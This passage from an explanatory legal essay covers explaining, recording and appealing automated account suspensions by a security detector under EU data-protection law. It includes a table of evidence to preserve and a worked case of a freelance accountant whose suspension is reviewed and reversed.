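Publishing the criteria may also help. When the case went back to the lower court, Malwarebytes argued that it had disclosed its definitions of "threat" and "malicious" and the criteria behind them, so a reasonable consumer would not have taken the labels to mean that Enigma's software was malware (Tushnet, 2024, *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*). This defence would be harder to use for a label from a black-box model with no stated criteria.

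### What to record

A company can't rely on recreating the evidence later. The vendor may have updated the detector, and some explanation methods give different answers on each run. A defensible record would preserve the following at the time of the decision:

| Item | What to keep | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original logs and files, their hashes, and the feature values the detector received | Whether the detector had the right data |
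| Model | The exact version, its settings and the software it ran on | Whether a rerun gives the same score |
| Score and threshold | Both numbers, and who set the threshold and when | Whether the block followed the company's rule |
| Explanation | The method, its version and settings, the baseline, the random seed and the text or chart the analyst saw | Whether the explanation is reproducible |
| Human decision | Who reviewed the alert, when, what they saw, what they decided and why | Whether the review was real |
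| Action | What the system blocked, for how long, and what the company told the person | Whether the response was proportionate |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash will almost certainly change, so the reviewer can detect tampering as long as the original hash is stored securely.

The random seed fixes the random choices an explanation method makes, so the same seed, software and settings should produce the same explanation, though it may still be wrong. Someone could also try several seeds and keep the most convenient result, so the software should set the seed in advance and log every run.

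A company may be unable to rerun a language model that a vendor hosts, because the vendor can change or withdraw the model. The company should therefore save the full instructions, the records the model received and its complete answer.

These records often contain personal data, so the company can't keep them forever. But deleting them after six months could be too soon, because a platform customer can complain on the last day of a six-month complaint period. The company should keep each record until the deadline for complaints has passed and any dispute is over.

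### Keeping detection methods secret

A company has a good reason to withhold some details, since attackers can use explanations to evade a detector. The conflict between explaining a detector and protecting it is greatest for counterfactuals, which may satisfy the GDPR but also help an intruder most directly.

Facts about the event are usually safer to disclose than facts about the detector. An intruder already knows which script they ran and which server it contacted, but may not know the detector's threshold or the other features it uses. Facts about the event are also much more useful to an innocent employee, who can, for example, explain what the script was for. The company may still need to delay disclosure if it is watching an intruder who doesn't know they have been detected.

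When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the CJEU requires it to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Because this decision must be made case by case, the CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

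The ruling didn't specifically address security. A company could argue that its detection rules are trade secrets, or rely on a national law that restricts access for purposes such as investigating crime. Such a law must be necessary and proportionate.

In a confidential review, the person can't correct evidence they never see. A judge could examine every feature weight and still not know that the unfamiliar server belongs to a software supplier. One solution is to let the person's lawyer or an independent expert examine the detector under a duty of confidentiality. EU rules for trade-secret lawsuits already let courts limit access to documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. An independent expert could also rerun the detector with changes the person suggests and report only whether the account would have stayed open.

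### One case from block to appeal

Suppose the accounts laptop belongs to a freelance accountant in an EU country, and the company doesn't pay her while her account is suspended. The script get_keys.ps1 runs at 02:04 on a Monday, the detector gives it a score of 0.93, and the system suspends her account. This is probably a significant decision based solely on automated processing, because she loses income and nobody reviews the alert.

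She asks for an explanation and a human review. The company first sends her a chart with "server age +0.30" and "hour +0.05". She can't tell which server it means, why these numbers led to a suspension or what she could do about it. A better reply would be:

> An automated system suspended your account at 02:04 on Monday. It used records of a script on your laptop, the server that the script contacted and the time. We suspend accounts when the system's risk score passes a set limit. Your score passed it mainly because no other company computer had contacted that server. If the script had contacted a server we already use, your account would have stayed open. No person reviewed the decision. Please tell us what you know about the script. The reviewer named below can restore your access.

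The reply omits the formula and the threshold but includes a counterfactual, which the company can check by rerunning the detector with a familiar server. As in the earlier example, the score falls to 0.40, below the threshold of 0.90. Subtracting the SHAP value of +0.30 would have given 0.63. The company should also give her the personal data it used, in a separate copy if necessary.

She replies that the IT department installed the script to renew software licences. The reviewer, who wasn't involved in setting up the automatic suspension, checks the maintenance schedule, examines the downloaded file and confirms with the supplier that it moved to a new server last week. The reviewer restores her access, records the reason and asks the company to pay her for the lost time. An engineer then checks whether the same update has led to other suspensions.

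If the reviewer upholds the suspension instead, she can complain to the data-protection authority or go to court. The company may argue that revealing the detector's features would help attackers, but it would have to show them to the authority or the court. An expert reruns the saved version of the detector on the saved input and gets a score of 0.93 again, which confirms that the system followed the company's rule. To judge whether the suspension was justified, the expert also needs the maintenance schedule, the downloaded file and the reviewer's notes.

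If the company kept only the score and the vendor has since updated the detector, a rerun might give a different score, such as 0.71. The company then couldn't show why the system suspended her or whether the new version had corrected a mistake.
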